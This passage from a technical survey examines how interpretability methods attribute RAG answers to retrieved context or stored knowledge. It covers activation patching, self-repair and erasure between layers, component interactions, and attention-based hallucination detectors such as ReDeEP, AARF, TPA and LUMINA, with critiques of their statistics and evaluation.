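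Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The context answer remained improbable in the model's intermediate states until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to have passed on a choice of source before the answer itself was available. Minder and colleagues next looked for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that represents this choice. With $u$ a vector of length one, and $h_s$ and $h_t$ the states from the two prompts, the patch is

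$$h_t' = h_t + \left(u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_t\right)u$$

The patch moves the second state to the first one's position along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The direction $u$ was trained to make the patch switch the answer as reliably as possible.

Finally, they deleted the instruction and set the position along $u$ to 6 to make the model answer from the passage, or to -6 to make it answer from memory. The fine-tuned model gave the right answer under both settings in 83% of cases, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction worked in 73% of cases for the original instruction-tuned model, which had never trained on the task. For the base model, it worked well when the prompt included examples but never worked without them.

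This result is a problem for all the scores in the previous two sections. A head that writes along $u$ can determine whether the model answers "Lyon" or "Paris" even if its direct contribution to the logit difference is zero. It may also have taken its information from the instruction rather than the passage, in which case a measure of copied text would miss it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

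Setting a direction to a chosen value shows that it can control the answer, but not that the model relies on it in an ordinary run. Shih and colleagues designed their experiments around this difference. Each pair of prompts made the same false claim about a colour, once as definite and once as an unverified rumour. They estimated a direction from separate prompts in which the claim was true, by subtracting the average internal state for rumours from the average for definite claims. These separate prompts did not conflict with the model's stored knowledge, so the direction could not simply encode such a conflict.

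In the conflict prompts, they then exchanged the two states' positions along this direction. If $s$ is the direction, scaled to length one, and $z = s \cdot h$ is a state's position along it, the rumour prompt's state becomes

$$h_L' = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

where $H$ marks the definite claim and $L$ the rumour. The definite prompt receives the rumour's value in the same way. They repeated the exchange at eight layers and let the model recompute after each. Every inserted value was therefore one that the model had produced naturally for the same claim.

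Let $p_H$ and $p_L$ be the rates at which the model follows the claim, and $p_{L \leftarrow H}$ the rate for rumours that have received the definite prompt's values. The reported quantity is

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

| Model | Gap closure (%) | 95% interval | Average effect per direction of exchange (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
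| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 61 to 75 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 48 to 64 | 28 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30 | 25 to 37 | 15 |

The formula adds two effects, so an exchange that completely swapped the model's behaviour would score 200%, not 100%. Replacing one prompt's values with the other's reproduced, on average, between 15% and 34% of the effect of the wording. This is clear evidence that the values play a causal role, but most of the effect must have passed through other parts of the model's computation.

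Exchanging values along random directions did almost nothing. This is a weak control, because the model's states may hardly vary along a random direction. Shih and colleagues also tested directions along which the states naturally vary more. In Qwen, the authority direction had about seven times the effect of the strongest of these. In Llama, the margin over one type of control was only 1.2, and in OLMo it was slight. The evidence that the authority direction in particular matters is therefore strong for Qwen but weak for Llama and OLMo.

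They also steered Qwen in the conventional way, by adding four times the average difference between definite claims and rumours, which raised the rate of following rumours from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times that difference from definite prompts lowered the rate from 90% to 6%. These changes were three or four times larger than the average natural one, which is the same problem as multiplying an FFN by ten. The figures therefore don't show that the direction accounts for nearly all of the model's choice, although anyone who saw only them would probably conclude that it does.

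In another experiment, exchanging values along two directions per layer instead of one raised the average effect in Qwen on unseen facts from 33% to 69%. But when Shih and colleagues shuffled the labels for definite claims and rumours and rebuilt the directions, the result was at least as good in all 99 attempts. This control showed that the second direction influenced the answer but was not specific to how the prompt presented the claim.

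The directions also transferred poorly between tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, the materials direction closed 57% of the gap, the colour direction closed 9%, and the strongest control closed 4%. However, values from the colour task closed 68% when inserted along the materials direction, and averages did about as well as values from individual prompts. The model may therefore represent roughly the same signal in both tasks, but along different directions.

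Facts about states and countries showed the clearest gap between what can be read from the model's internal states and what the model uses. Shih and colleagues took a direction from one of these subjects and applied it to the other, where it distinguished definite claims from rumours with an AUC of at least 0.995. The wording changed how often the model followed the claim by 45 to 49 percentage points, but exchanging values along that direction had an effect of at most 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states at any of the model's 28 layers.

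This shows that information can be easy to read from a layer even when changing it there has little effect on the answer. It does not prove that the model ignores the information, because these tests changed one layer at a time, and single-layer exchanges had smaller effects in the colour task too. An exchange at eight layers, along directions from the same subject, might have changed the answer. For RAG, even a near-perfect AUC would not establish that the model uses what a score measures.

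### Statistical tests of LUMINA's scores

Yeh and colleagues tried to validate LUMINA without changing any internal values. They used RAGTruth and the same four models to test two predictions about the use of context, in addition to the two about stored knowledge discussed in the previous section.

| Score | Prediction | t-statistics across models |
|---|---|---|
| Use of context | Higher with retrieved documents than without | 73.5 to 94.2 |
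| Use of context | Higher for summaries than for question answering | 6.2 to 27.7 |
| Use of stored knowledge | Higher without retrieved documents than with them | 91.0 to 109.3 |
| Use of stored knowledge | Higher for descriptions from structured data than for summaries | 7.7 to 15.9 |

All sixteen results were significant at the 0.001 level, but with more than 65,000 tokens, even a very small difference can be. If the tokens were divided equally between two tasks, a t-statistic of 6.2 would correspond to a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations. Assuming normal distributions, a random token from a summary would then score higher than one from question answering only about 51% of the time. Such a difference may be real, but it is almost no use for judging an individual answer.

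The tests also seem to treat tokens in the same response as independent. Suppose each response has 120 tokens and any two of their scores have a correlation of 0.2. The effective sample is then about 25 times smaller, and each t-statistic shrinks by a factor of five. The comparisons with and without documents would still be highly significant, but the t-statistic for the weakest comparison between tasks would fall to about 1.2, which is not significant. Averaging the scores within each response before testing would avoid guessing the correlation.

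The tests also have a logical weakness that a larger sample would not fix. Yeh and colleagues conclude that a score that passes all four tests reflects the corresponding use of knowledge, but a score can pass them all for another reason. The first prediction is almost built into the measure, since the context score itself compares retrieved documents with random ones. A model that responded only to a document's general topic would probably pass. The comparisons between tasks assume that summaries draw more on the context than answers do, which is plausible, but the dataset does not record whether they do.

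Conflict prompts would allow a more demanding test. A researcher could run the same passage and question twice, using Minder and colleagues' direction to push the model toward the passage in one run and toward memory in the other. Only the choice of source would differ. A valid measure of stored knowledge should be higher when the model answers "Paris" from memory than when it answers "Lyon" from the passage. The Parametric Knowledge Score and LUMINA's processing rate could both fail this test, because neither measures which answer a layer favours.

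## Conditions under which the measurements mislead

A component's direct contribution often differs from the effect of removing it, and either number can mislead. In the worked example, attention-2 writes +3.0 toward "Lyon". If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the raw total from 1.6 to -1.4 and change the answer to "Paris". But FFN-2's input includes attention-2's output, so FFN-2's output can change too. If FFN-2 writes only -0.2 instead of -1.8 when attention-2 is missing, the total falls only to 0.2 and the answer is still "Lyon". Attention-2 then has a direct contribution of 3.0 but a total effect of 1.4.

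### Compensation by later layers

Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. Its symptom is a removal that does less damage than the direct contribution predicts.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers partly compensate when an earlier layer is removed. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts without passages, replacing the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, this changed the leading answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected at least that much change, because the replacement could also disrupt later layers. Removing an attention layer often made a later one contribute more to the leading answer. Late FFNs, which usually lowered that answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers,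 the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had blamed for the effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution. In their example, the logit fell by 1.4 and the direct contribution fell by 3.0, so self-repair was $-1.4 - (-3.0) = 1.6$. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the lost contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Removing a head on a single prompt therefore gives only weak evidence about that head.

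Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, which lowers the scale it is divided by. This helps maintain the logit of a single token, but it can increase the drop in a logit difference. If FFN-2 had not responded, the raw total would have been -1.4. Dividing it by 1.6 instead of 2 gives -0.88 instead of -0.70, which is further from the original 0.8.

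Later papers disagree about what the responding components were doing before the removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes dormant backups that take over. Gong and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small on sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people. Removing the three heads that mainly write the name cut its lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs after the removal, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups were evidently doing some of the repair, but they were not quite dormant beforehand, since they already contributed 0.57 before the removal.

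Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal removes the opposition and no component has to switch on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then moved those neurons in steps from their values for a true statement to their values for a matching false one. Of 81 later directions that the neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Straight lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at settings in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate.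 But the experiments covered a single task, and they had selected the directions for their links to words such as "true" and "wrong".

Removing retrieval heads may change other heads in two ways at once. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten retrieval heads one by one from a 410-million-parameter Pythia model steadily increased the contribution of backup heads and weakened the heads that suppress copying, almost to nothing by the tenth removal.

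The disagreement matters for RAG because it affects how to interpret FFN-2's -1.8. The working hypothesis attributes this value to the pull of a stored "Paris", yet removing attention-2 eliminates -1.6 of it. FFN-2 might be dampening whatever answer attention promotes, as the late FFNs did in the Chinchilla model. Or it might be using the company's name, supplied by attention-2, to recall "Paris".

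Patching attention-2's output can help distinguish the two. If FFN-2 responds in proportion, its output is about $-0.2 - 0.53a$, where $a$ is what attention-2 writes. In the agreeing version of the prompt, attention-2 writes -1.0. With that value inserted into the conflicting run, a dampening layer should write about +0.3, toward "Lyon", while a layer that recalls "Paris" should still favour "Paris". Halving attention-2's output should bring FFN-2's output to -1.0 if the response is proportional, but should barely change it if FFN-2 is a backup that switches on only after a large loss.

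The general check for compensation is to do each removal twice, once with all later components free to respond and once with them held at their original outputs. The gap between the results, 1.6 in the example, is the compensation. Huang and Liu used this kind of control in their study of number preferences, where two replacements of attention outputs had similar direct contributions but different final effects. Holding the later FFNs fixed shrank the difference in final effects from 0.119 to 0.0025 nats, so nearly all of it came from how those FFNs responded.

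### Erasure and cancelling credits

Later layers can cancel what an earlier layer wrote even in an ordinary run, when no researcher intervenes. Suppose attention-1 writes an extra +4.0 toward "Lyon" in every prompt, for some purpose unrelated to the question, and FFN-2 cancels it with an extra -4.0. The prediction does not change, but the raw total for the two attention blocks rises from 3.6 to 7.6, and the total for the FFNs falls from -2.2 to -6.2. The passage and the stored knowledge then appear to be in strong conflict, although the extra amounts came from neither.

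In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six of the eight heads in the third layer of a four-layer model together removed about 91% of what one head in the first layer had written. Hiding that head's output from the value inputs of the erasing heads stopped most of the removal. Direct logit attribution gave the writing head and the erasing heads credits that tended to cancel, with a correlation of -0.70 across predictions.

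The symptom is thus a pair of large credits with opposite signs that grow and shrink together. To test whether such a credit reflects the prompt, Janiak and colleagues gave the writing head unrelated text as its input. One prompt said that something was on either the top or the bottom of a cupboard, and attribution credited the head with raising "bottom" above "top". The credit stayed about the same across 300 unrelated texts, so the head could not have been using the sentence about the cupboard. The same test greatly changed the credits of other high-scoring heads. In the conflict example, attention-1's extra +4.0 would stay about the same under this test, which would show that it doesn't reflect the prompt. Subtracting the agreeing version's credits from the conflicting version's would remove the extra +4.0 if it was the same in both.

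Erasure is easy to confuse with self-repair, because in both cases removing the early component may leave the answer unchanged. McGrath and colleagues separate them with a small model in which the output is $y = x + f$. Under erasure, $f = -x$, so $x$ never reaches the output. Under self-repair, $f$ is zero until someone removes $x$, and then takes its place. One can therefore check whether what the component wrote, $b$, is still in the final stream of the ordinary run, using the projection ratio of Janiak and colleagues:

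$$\text{PR}(x^L, b) = \frac{x^L \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio near 1 means the vector is still there, and a ratio near 0 means something has cancelled it. But another component that writes in the same direction can raise the ratio, so it is best to track the ratio layer by layer.

Partial cancellation seems to be routine in larger models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about -0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer's output oppose it more. The outputs of attention blocks tended to align with one another, while those of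 FFNs tended to oppose the outputs of both the previous FFN and the attention block before them.

Text without any retrieved passage also gives negative cosines, which weakens Dassen and colleagues' reading of a negative pathway alignment score as a sign that the FFN is negating information from the context. A cosine lower than usual for the same layer and kind of token would count as evidence. The kind of token matters because numbers, dates and punctuation received more corrections than ordinary words. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible meanings and the next removes those that do not fit, but they did not test this. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, which is one reason to be cautious about applying GPT-2 results to the Llama models common in RAG research.

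### Interactions between components

Compensation and erasure make the effect of one component depend on another. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual estimate from activation patching mixes a component's own effect with these interactions. In GPT-2, this made some components look irrelevant when their importance depended on other components, and made some others look more important than they were.

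The simplest way to test for an interaction between two components is to remove each one separately and then both together.

| | FFN-2 present | FFN-2 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-2 present | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Attention-2 removed | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Removing attention-2 lowers the total by 1.4 if FFN-2 is present and by 3.0 if it is not. Removing FFN-2 raises the total by 1.8 if attention-2 is present but only by 0.2 otherwise. With $A$ for attention-2 and $F$ for FFN-2, and subscripts for what the researcher has removed, the interaction is

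$$I = y_{\text{none}} - y_{A} - y_{F} + y_{AF} = 1.6 - 0.2 - 3.4 + 0.4 = -1.6$$

If the two effects were additive, $I$ would be zero. Here $I$ is $-1.6$, because removing attention-2 changed FFN-2's output by $+1.6$ and changed no other component's output.

The choice of outcome can create or hide an interaction. With the final scale frozen at 2, the interaction in the logit difference is -0.8. If the scale is instead 1.6 without attention-2, 1.7 without FFN-2 and 1.4 without either, the interaction becomes -1.04. Normalisation alone accounts for the additional -0.24. Probabilities distort the interaction further because the softmax curve flattens at its ends. It is therefore clearest to look for interactions between blocks in the raw totals and report the real logit difference alongside.

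Testing every pair of heads in a thousand-head model would take about half a million joint removals. Gong and colleagues avoid this by choosing one set of heads in advance. They measure how much removing each remaining head changes the output, first with the chosen set present and then with it missing. The increase in effect when the set is missing includes all interactions between that head and the set, including those among several heads. In the experiment with two names, removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ranking heads by the increase in each head's effect identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Results were weaker beyond this well-studied case. In 12 further tests, the ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the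 average rank correlation was only 0.12.

A recent result seems to show that interactions hardly matter. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to repeat words from earlier in the prompt even when they don't answer the question. A true sentence about the capital of Japan, for instance, makes the model more likely to give "Tokyo" as the capital of China. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads whose removal reduces this error and divided them into three groups: those whose removal helps with all kinds of facts, further heads for a family of related facts, and further heads for a single kind. A regression on which groups were removed explained 57.2% of the variance in how far the correct answer recovered. Adding every interaction between the groups raised this only to 57.8%.

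Those added terms describe interactions among three groups of attention heads, not between attention and FFNs, because the FFNs could change their output in every condition. A proportional response by the FFNs would produce this same result. Suppose that attention-2 consists of two heads that write +2.0 and +1.0, and FFN-2 offsets 53% of whatever they write. Removing the first head lowers the total by 0.93, removing the second lowers it by 0.47, and removing both lowers it by 1.4, which is the sum. The heads do not interact, but FFN-2 has offset more than half of each one's direct contribution. The regression also covers many kinds of facts, so interactions that differ in sign from one kind to another could cancel.

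### Heads chosen on narrow data

Studies of RAG usually select attention heads using one type of prompt and name the heads after it. A head that copies the city in questions about company headquarters may do something different in most other text, or something more general.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool for examining what a head does across a broad sample of text. They used it to re-examine heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that earlier work had studied on single tasks. One head, which helped to track the width of a line of text, also linked the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776 and joined the pieces of long words. Another head selected the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice. It seemed to copy whatever the model had marked as relevant and was about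 to mention. A score measured on general text would mix unrelated jobs for a head like the first. The second head's label was merely too specific, and a head like it may well be useful for RAG.

A head can also attend to a word to read information about something else. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in a text about Zambia. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. In a retrieved passage, a head could read "Lyon" from the position of a comma or a line break, and a researcher who looked only at the weight on the city's name would miss it.

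A head can also follow a rule such as "attend to a city in the passage if there is one, and otherwise to the company's name", simply by matching the city more strongly than the name. Luger and colleagues point out that studying one pair of tokens at a time cannot reveal this kind of competition between tokens. The head would look like a copying head in the conflict prompt and like one that fetches stored knowledge when there is no passage. Measuring it in all four versions of the prompt would show that it switches between the two behaviors.

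Varying the data used for selection also helps. Zheng and Shi repeated their search separately on 19 kinds of facts, and 75 of the 80 heads found in a search on mixed data also appeared in at least one of these narrower searches. Removing heads that the narrower searches rarely found had almost no effect. Removing the mixed set also did less harm to ordinary factual completions than removing heads chosen for a single kind of fact. Researchers should test retrieval heads similarly, by selecting them on several kinds of question, evaluating them on others, and checking how their removal affects the model on text without a passage.

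### Designs that change a step of the measurement

**Normalisation after each block.** Gemma 2 normalises the output of each attention block and FFN before adding it to the stream. If $o^h$ is what head $h$ writes, the block adds

$$a^l = \gamma \odot \frac{\sum_h o^h}{\text{rms}\left(\sum_h o^h\right)}$$

where rms is the root mean square of the entries and $\gamma$ a vector of learned constants. The step that changes is dividing a block's output among its heads, because removing one head rescales all the others. A researcher can freeze this scale, with the same kind of error as freezing the final one. Measuring or changing the output at the wrong point is a bigger risk. Multiplying an FFN's output by ten before this normalisation has practically no effect, so an intervention like that of Sun and colleagues would seem to show that the layer is irrelevant. The length of what the FFN finally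 adds is also nearly fixed by $\gamma$, which leaves Dassen and colleagues' parametric force score with little to measure.

**Shared keys and values.** Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by four heads. Every head has its own attention weights and its own part of the output matrix, so the formula for its direct contribution still works. But replacing a stored value vector at "Lyon" changes four heads at once, so an effect that seems to come from one head may come from the others in its group. Replacing a single head's output avoids this problem. If an experiment does intervene on keys or values, its random controls should be whole groups of four heads that share them.

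**Mixture-of-experts layers.** As in DeepSeek-V4, a router chooses a few of the FFN's smaller networks, or experts, for each token:

$$f^l = \sum_{e \in S(x)} g_e(x)\, E_e(x)$$

where $S(x)$ is the chosen set, $E_e$ an expert and $g_e$ its weight. The sum still has a direct contribution, but comparisons between runs become harder to interpret. Changing "Paris" to "Lyon" in the passage may change the output of the same experts, or bring in different ones. A small change upstream can also cause a sudden jump when it tips the router's choice. The sign of this is a difference between two runs that appears all at once as a researcher gradually scales an earlier component. Repeating the second run with the first run's choice of experts separates the two causes.

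**Sliding-window attention.** In some layers of some models, each position can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the attention weight from the last position to a passage 6,000 tokens back is always zero in those layers, so the total over the passage doesn't measure the model's preference for memory. The passage can still affect the last position indirectly, because a position between them can take information from the passage in one layer and pass it on in the next. Attention totals and random control heads should therefore come only from layers whose window reaches the passage, but a test of the passage's whole influence has to include these indirect routes.

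**Linear attention.** Some newer layers replace the list of past tokens with a matrix of fixed size, which each token updates. In a simple version with a decay factor $\alpha_t$,

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{j \le t} \left(\prod_{m=j+1}^{t} \alpha_m\right)(q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value vectors. One can still write the output as a sum over tokens, but the weights can be negative and need not add up to one, so the passage no longer has a "share" of attention. Later tokens also reduce the weight of earlier ones. Attention blocking changes most, since there is no softmax score to set to minus infinity. The researcher has to run the layer again and leave the passage's updates out of the matrix. In versions where a new token overwrites related entries, leaving out one token changes how much of the others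 survives, and even the simple sum fails to describe the effect of a deletion.

Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several steps, and every position can attend to positions before and after it. There is no single last position at which to measure, and a contribution can change between steps. Tokens in the passage can take in the question even if it comes later, so splitting attention by position no longer separates the passage from the question. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found such mixing between positions in LLaDA-8B, in tests without a retrieved passage. The first attention layer copied the wording of the requested relation into the entity's position, and the FFNs of the next eight layers retrieved the fact from the combination.

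Guo and colleagues' experiments also show that results can depend on how many layers are tested at once, which is a concern for ordinary models too. When they restored internal values ten layers at a time, two groups of layers seemed to matter. Restoring one layer at a time showed that the later peak was the sum of many small effects, not a second site of retrieval. But single-layer tests alone would have missed the joint effect of the FFNs in layers 1 to 8. Together these scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the answer, while individual FFNs scored about 0.03 or less. Geva and colleagues' 2023 experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J also used windows of several layers, so the exact layers they identified deserve the same single-layer check.

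Nobody has established how common compensation and erasure are in most of these designs. Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether neighbouring layers correct each other in mixture-of-experts models, models with gated attention, and state-space models, which, like linear attention, carry a fixed-size state.

### Long documents and long reasoning

Long prompts make several of these problems worse. Patrawala and colleagues found that each token has about one more correction between neighbouring layers for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. The average for different tokens in Llama 3.1 8B ranges from about 8 to 12, so this increase is not negligible. A detector that treats opposition between FFNs and attention as a sign of trouble could therefore respond to prompt length. Comparing supported and unsupported answers at similar positions would show whether it does.

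Long prompts also tend to contain the answer more than once. Suppose that two passages both give "Lyon" and the logit difference is 0.8. Deleting either passage alone might lower it to 0.7, and deleting both might lower it to -1.0. Deleting one passage at a time would then suggest that the model barely uses them. Applying the same two-by-two design to passages instead of components gives an interaction of -1.6.

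Storage is also a limit. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B compute about five trillion attention weights, or 10 terabytes at two bytes each. Keeping only the weights from a single answer position reduces this to 0.2 gigabytes but leaves out every indirect route through other positions. The heads that matter most may also be the least familiar. Luger and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on heads that regularly attend to text far back in the prompt.

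When a model reasons before answering, it can choose between sources before it reaches the final answer. It might write that the passage gives Lyon, recall that the company used to be in Paris, and decide that the passage is more recent. It can then copy "Lyon" from its own reasoning, so attention to the passage at the final answer may be close to zero even though the passage decided the answer. If the model instead recalls "Paris" early on and later copies it, the final step looks like use of the prompt even though the answer came from stored knowledge. The place to measure is the first point in the reasoning where both cities are still possible. A researcher can then swap the city in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the final answer follows the edit, measurements at that answer describe copying from the reasoning, not the original choice of source.

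Matched prompts are also hard to compare because the conflicting and agreeing versions will usually produce different reasoning, and so may two runs of the same prompt if the model samples its words at random. Forcing the same reasoning text in both runs removes that difference but does not make the internal states equal. Huang and Liu changed one neuron just before a model wrote its answer and then stopped intervening. The original and altered runs both began with the token "1", but the original continued to 17 and the altered run to 15, because the influence of the change persisted in the stored keys and values of earlier positions. Similarly, two runs with identical reasoning text can carry forward different information from the passage.

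### Which models outsiders can measure

All of the internal measurements require access to a model's weights or activations, which the developers of the strongest closed models do not give outsiders. Anthropic's researchers could study Haiku 3.5 because they work at the company. Other people can browse precomputed results for a selection of its heads in an online demonstration, but cannot run their own conflict prompts.

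Open models offer much more. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. That averages just under 1,000 heads per model, slightly fewer than Llama 2 7B has, so most of the models seem to be small. The experiments on self-repair and erasure described here also used models of at most about 9 billion parameters. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measured repair in Pythia, OPT and Llama models, but its experiments removed contributions of different sizes from each, so they do not show which model repairs itself most.

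Outsiders studying a closed model can use only measures that need no internal access, such as editing or deleting the retrieved passages. Running the same prompts through an open model gives a layer-by-layer account of only that model, even if both models give identical answers.

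## Using the scores to detect unsupported answers

A score can help find errors even if it doesn't measure what its name suggests. Much of the research behind these scores aims to take a correct passage and a model's answer and estimate how likely it is that the passage doesn't support the answer.

To build a detector from the scores, a researcher first computes them for every head and layer on responses labeled as supported or unsupported, and keeps the scores that differ most between the two groups. The researcher then fits weights that combine these scores into one number per response, and sets a threshold above which the system flags the response. Finally, the researcher must test the detector on responses not used in any of these steps, because with a thousand heads to choose from and a few hundred responses, some heads will separate the two groups by luck.

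AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but it doesn't show what share of flags would be correct in use. Suppose a detector flags 70% of unsupported answers and 30% of supported ones. If half of all answers are unsupported, 70% of its flags are correct, but if only 5% are unsupported, that falls to 11%. RAGTruth is close to the first case, with unsupported content in 46% to 56% of each model's test responses, judging by precision figures from Yeh and colleagues.

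### ReDeEP's detector

ReDeEP, the detector from Sun and colleagues, subtracts its measure of context use from its measure of stored knowledge. For token $t$ of a response,

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \sum_{l \in F} \alpha\, \text{PKS}_t^{l} \;-\; \sum_{(l,h) \in A} \beta\, \text{ECS}_t^{l,h}$$

where $F$ is the chosen set of Knowledge FFNs, $A$ the chosen set of copying heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. The score for the response is the average over its tokens. A second version works on chunks of text instead of tokens.

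The detector presumably rescales both scores before combining them, a step the formula seems to leave out. Parametric Knowledge Scores are tiny, while the External Context Score is a cosine, so without rescaling, the parametric term would hardly matter if the weights were of similar size. Suppose the detector rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and uses one FFN, one head, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$. A response with a parametric score of 0.7 and a context score of 0.4 gets $0.7 - 0.24 = 0.46$. A response with scores of 0.5 and 0.8 gets $0.5 - 0.48 = 0.02$. A threshold of 0.3 would flag only the first response.

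Sun and colleagues chose the number of heads, the number of FFNs and $\beta$ separately for each model and dataset, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. These are the settings and results for the chunk version:

| Model | Dataset | Heads | FFNs | $\beta$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.7458 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly (AC) | 7 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.7949 |
| Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth | 9 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.8244 |
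| Llama 2 13B | Dolly (AC) | 11 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8420 |
| Llama 3 8B | RAGTruth | 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.7285 |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly (AC) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7354 |

An AUC of 0.7458 means the detector ranks a random unsupported response above a random supported one about three times in four. This is useful, but the detector's settings are hard to interpret as facts about the models. For Llama 2 13B, the weight on context use is nine times larger on one dataset than on the other. The token version for Llama 3 8B uses 30 of the model's 32 FFNs on RAGTruth, so "Knowledge FFN" no longer describes a special kind of layer.

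Most of the token version's performance on RAGTruth comes from the context score. Used alone, that score had AUCs of 0.7234, 0.8040 and 0.7336 for the three models, and adding the parametric score raised them by only 0.01 to 0.02. In the chunk version, adding the parametric score raised the AUC by 0.04 for the two smaller models and by 0.10 for Llama 2 13B. As Sun and colleagues argue, the combination beats either score alone in every case.

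### AARF: acting on the detector's warning

Sun and colleagues also use the detector while the model is generating text. Their method, Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF), is the gentler intervention mentioned earlier. Whenever $\mathcal{H}_t$ exceeds a threshold, AARF scales up the copying heads' outputs and scales down those of the Knowledge FFNs. The scaling constants were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly (AC).

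In the worked example, suppose that attention-2 is a copying head, FFN-2 is a Knowledge FFN, and nothing else changes. With the RAGTruth constants, attention-2 writes +15.0 and FFN-2 writes -0.36. The raw total rises from 1.6 to about 15.0, and the logit difference from 0.8 to 7.5. The Dolly constants give a logit difference of 2.75. The RAGTruth constants make "Lyon" almost certain, but they also make attention-2 copy five times as much of everything else it attends to. If a model has misread the passage, as with the ultrasound dates in RAGTruth, stronger copying could reinforce the error.

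AARF's favourable result came from comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the more truthful of two answers. But the prompt labelled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline", always put AARF first, and discouraged ties. This would give AARF an advantage if GPT-4o tends to prefer the first answer or is biased against one labelled "Baseline". Using neutral labels and repeating each comparison in the opposite order would remove most of this problem.

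### Detectors with many fitted features and with none

TPA, from Lu and colleagues, gives a classifier many more features. It credits each token to seven sources, from the passage to the final normalisation, and averages the credits separately for each of 18 parts of speech. The reasoning is that a large FFN credit is normal for "the" but suspicious for a name. The resulting 126 numbers per response go to five classifiers built from decision trees.

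LUMINA goes to the other extreme. Yeh and colleagues use all layers and no labels, and combine their two scores with a fixed weight:

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \lambda\, I_t - (1-\lambda)\, E_t, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

Here $I_t$ is the information processing rate, adjusted for the generated token's probability, and $E_t$ is the distance between predictions made with real documents and those made with random ones. The response's score is again an average over tokens.

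| Detector | What it fits to labelled responses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, chunk version | Heads, FFNs and $\beta$ | 0.7458 | 0.8244 | 0.7285 |
| TPA | Classifiers on 126 features | 0.7873 | 0.8681 | 0.8211 |
| LUMINA | Nothing | 0.7646 | 0.8569 | 0.7446 |
| Average token entropy | Nothing | 0.6964 | 0.7677 | 0.7072 |

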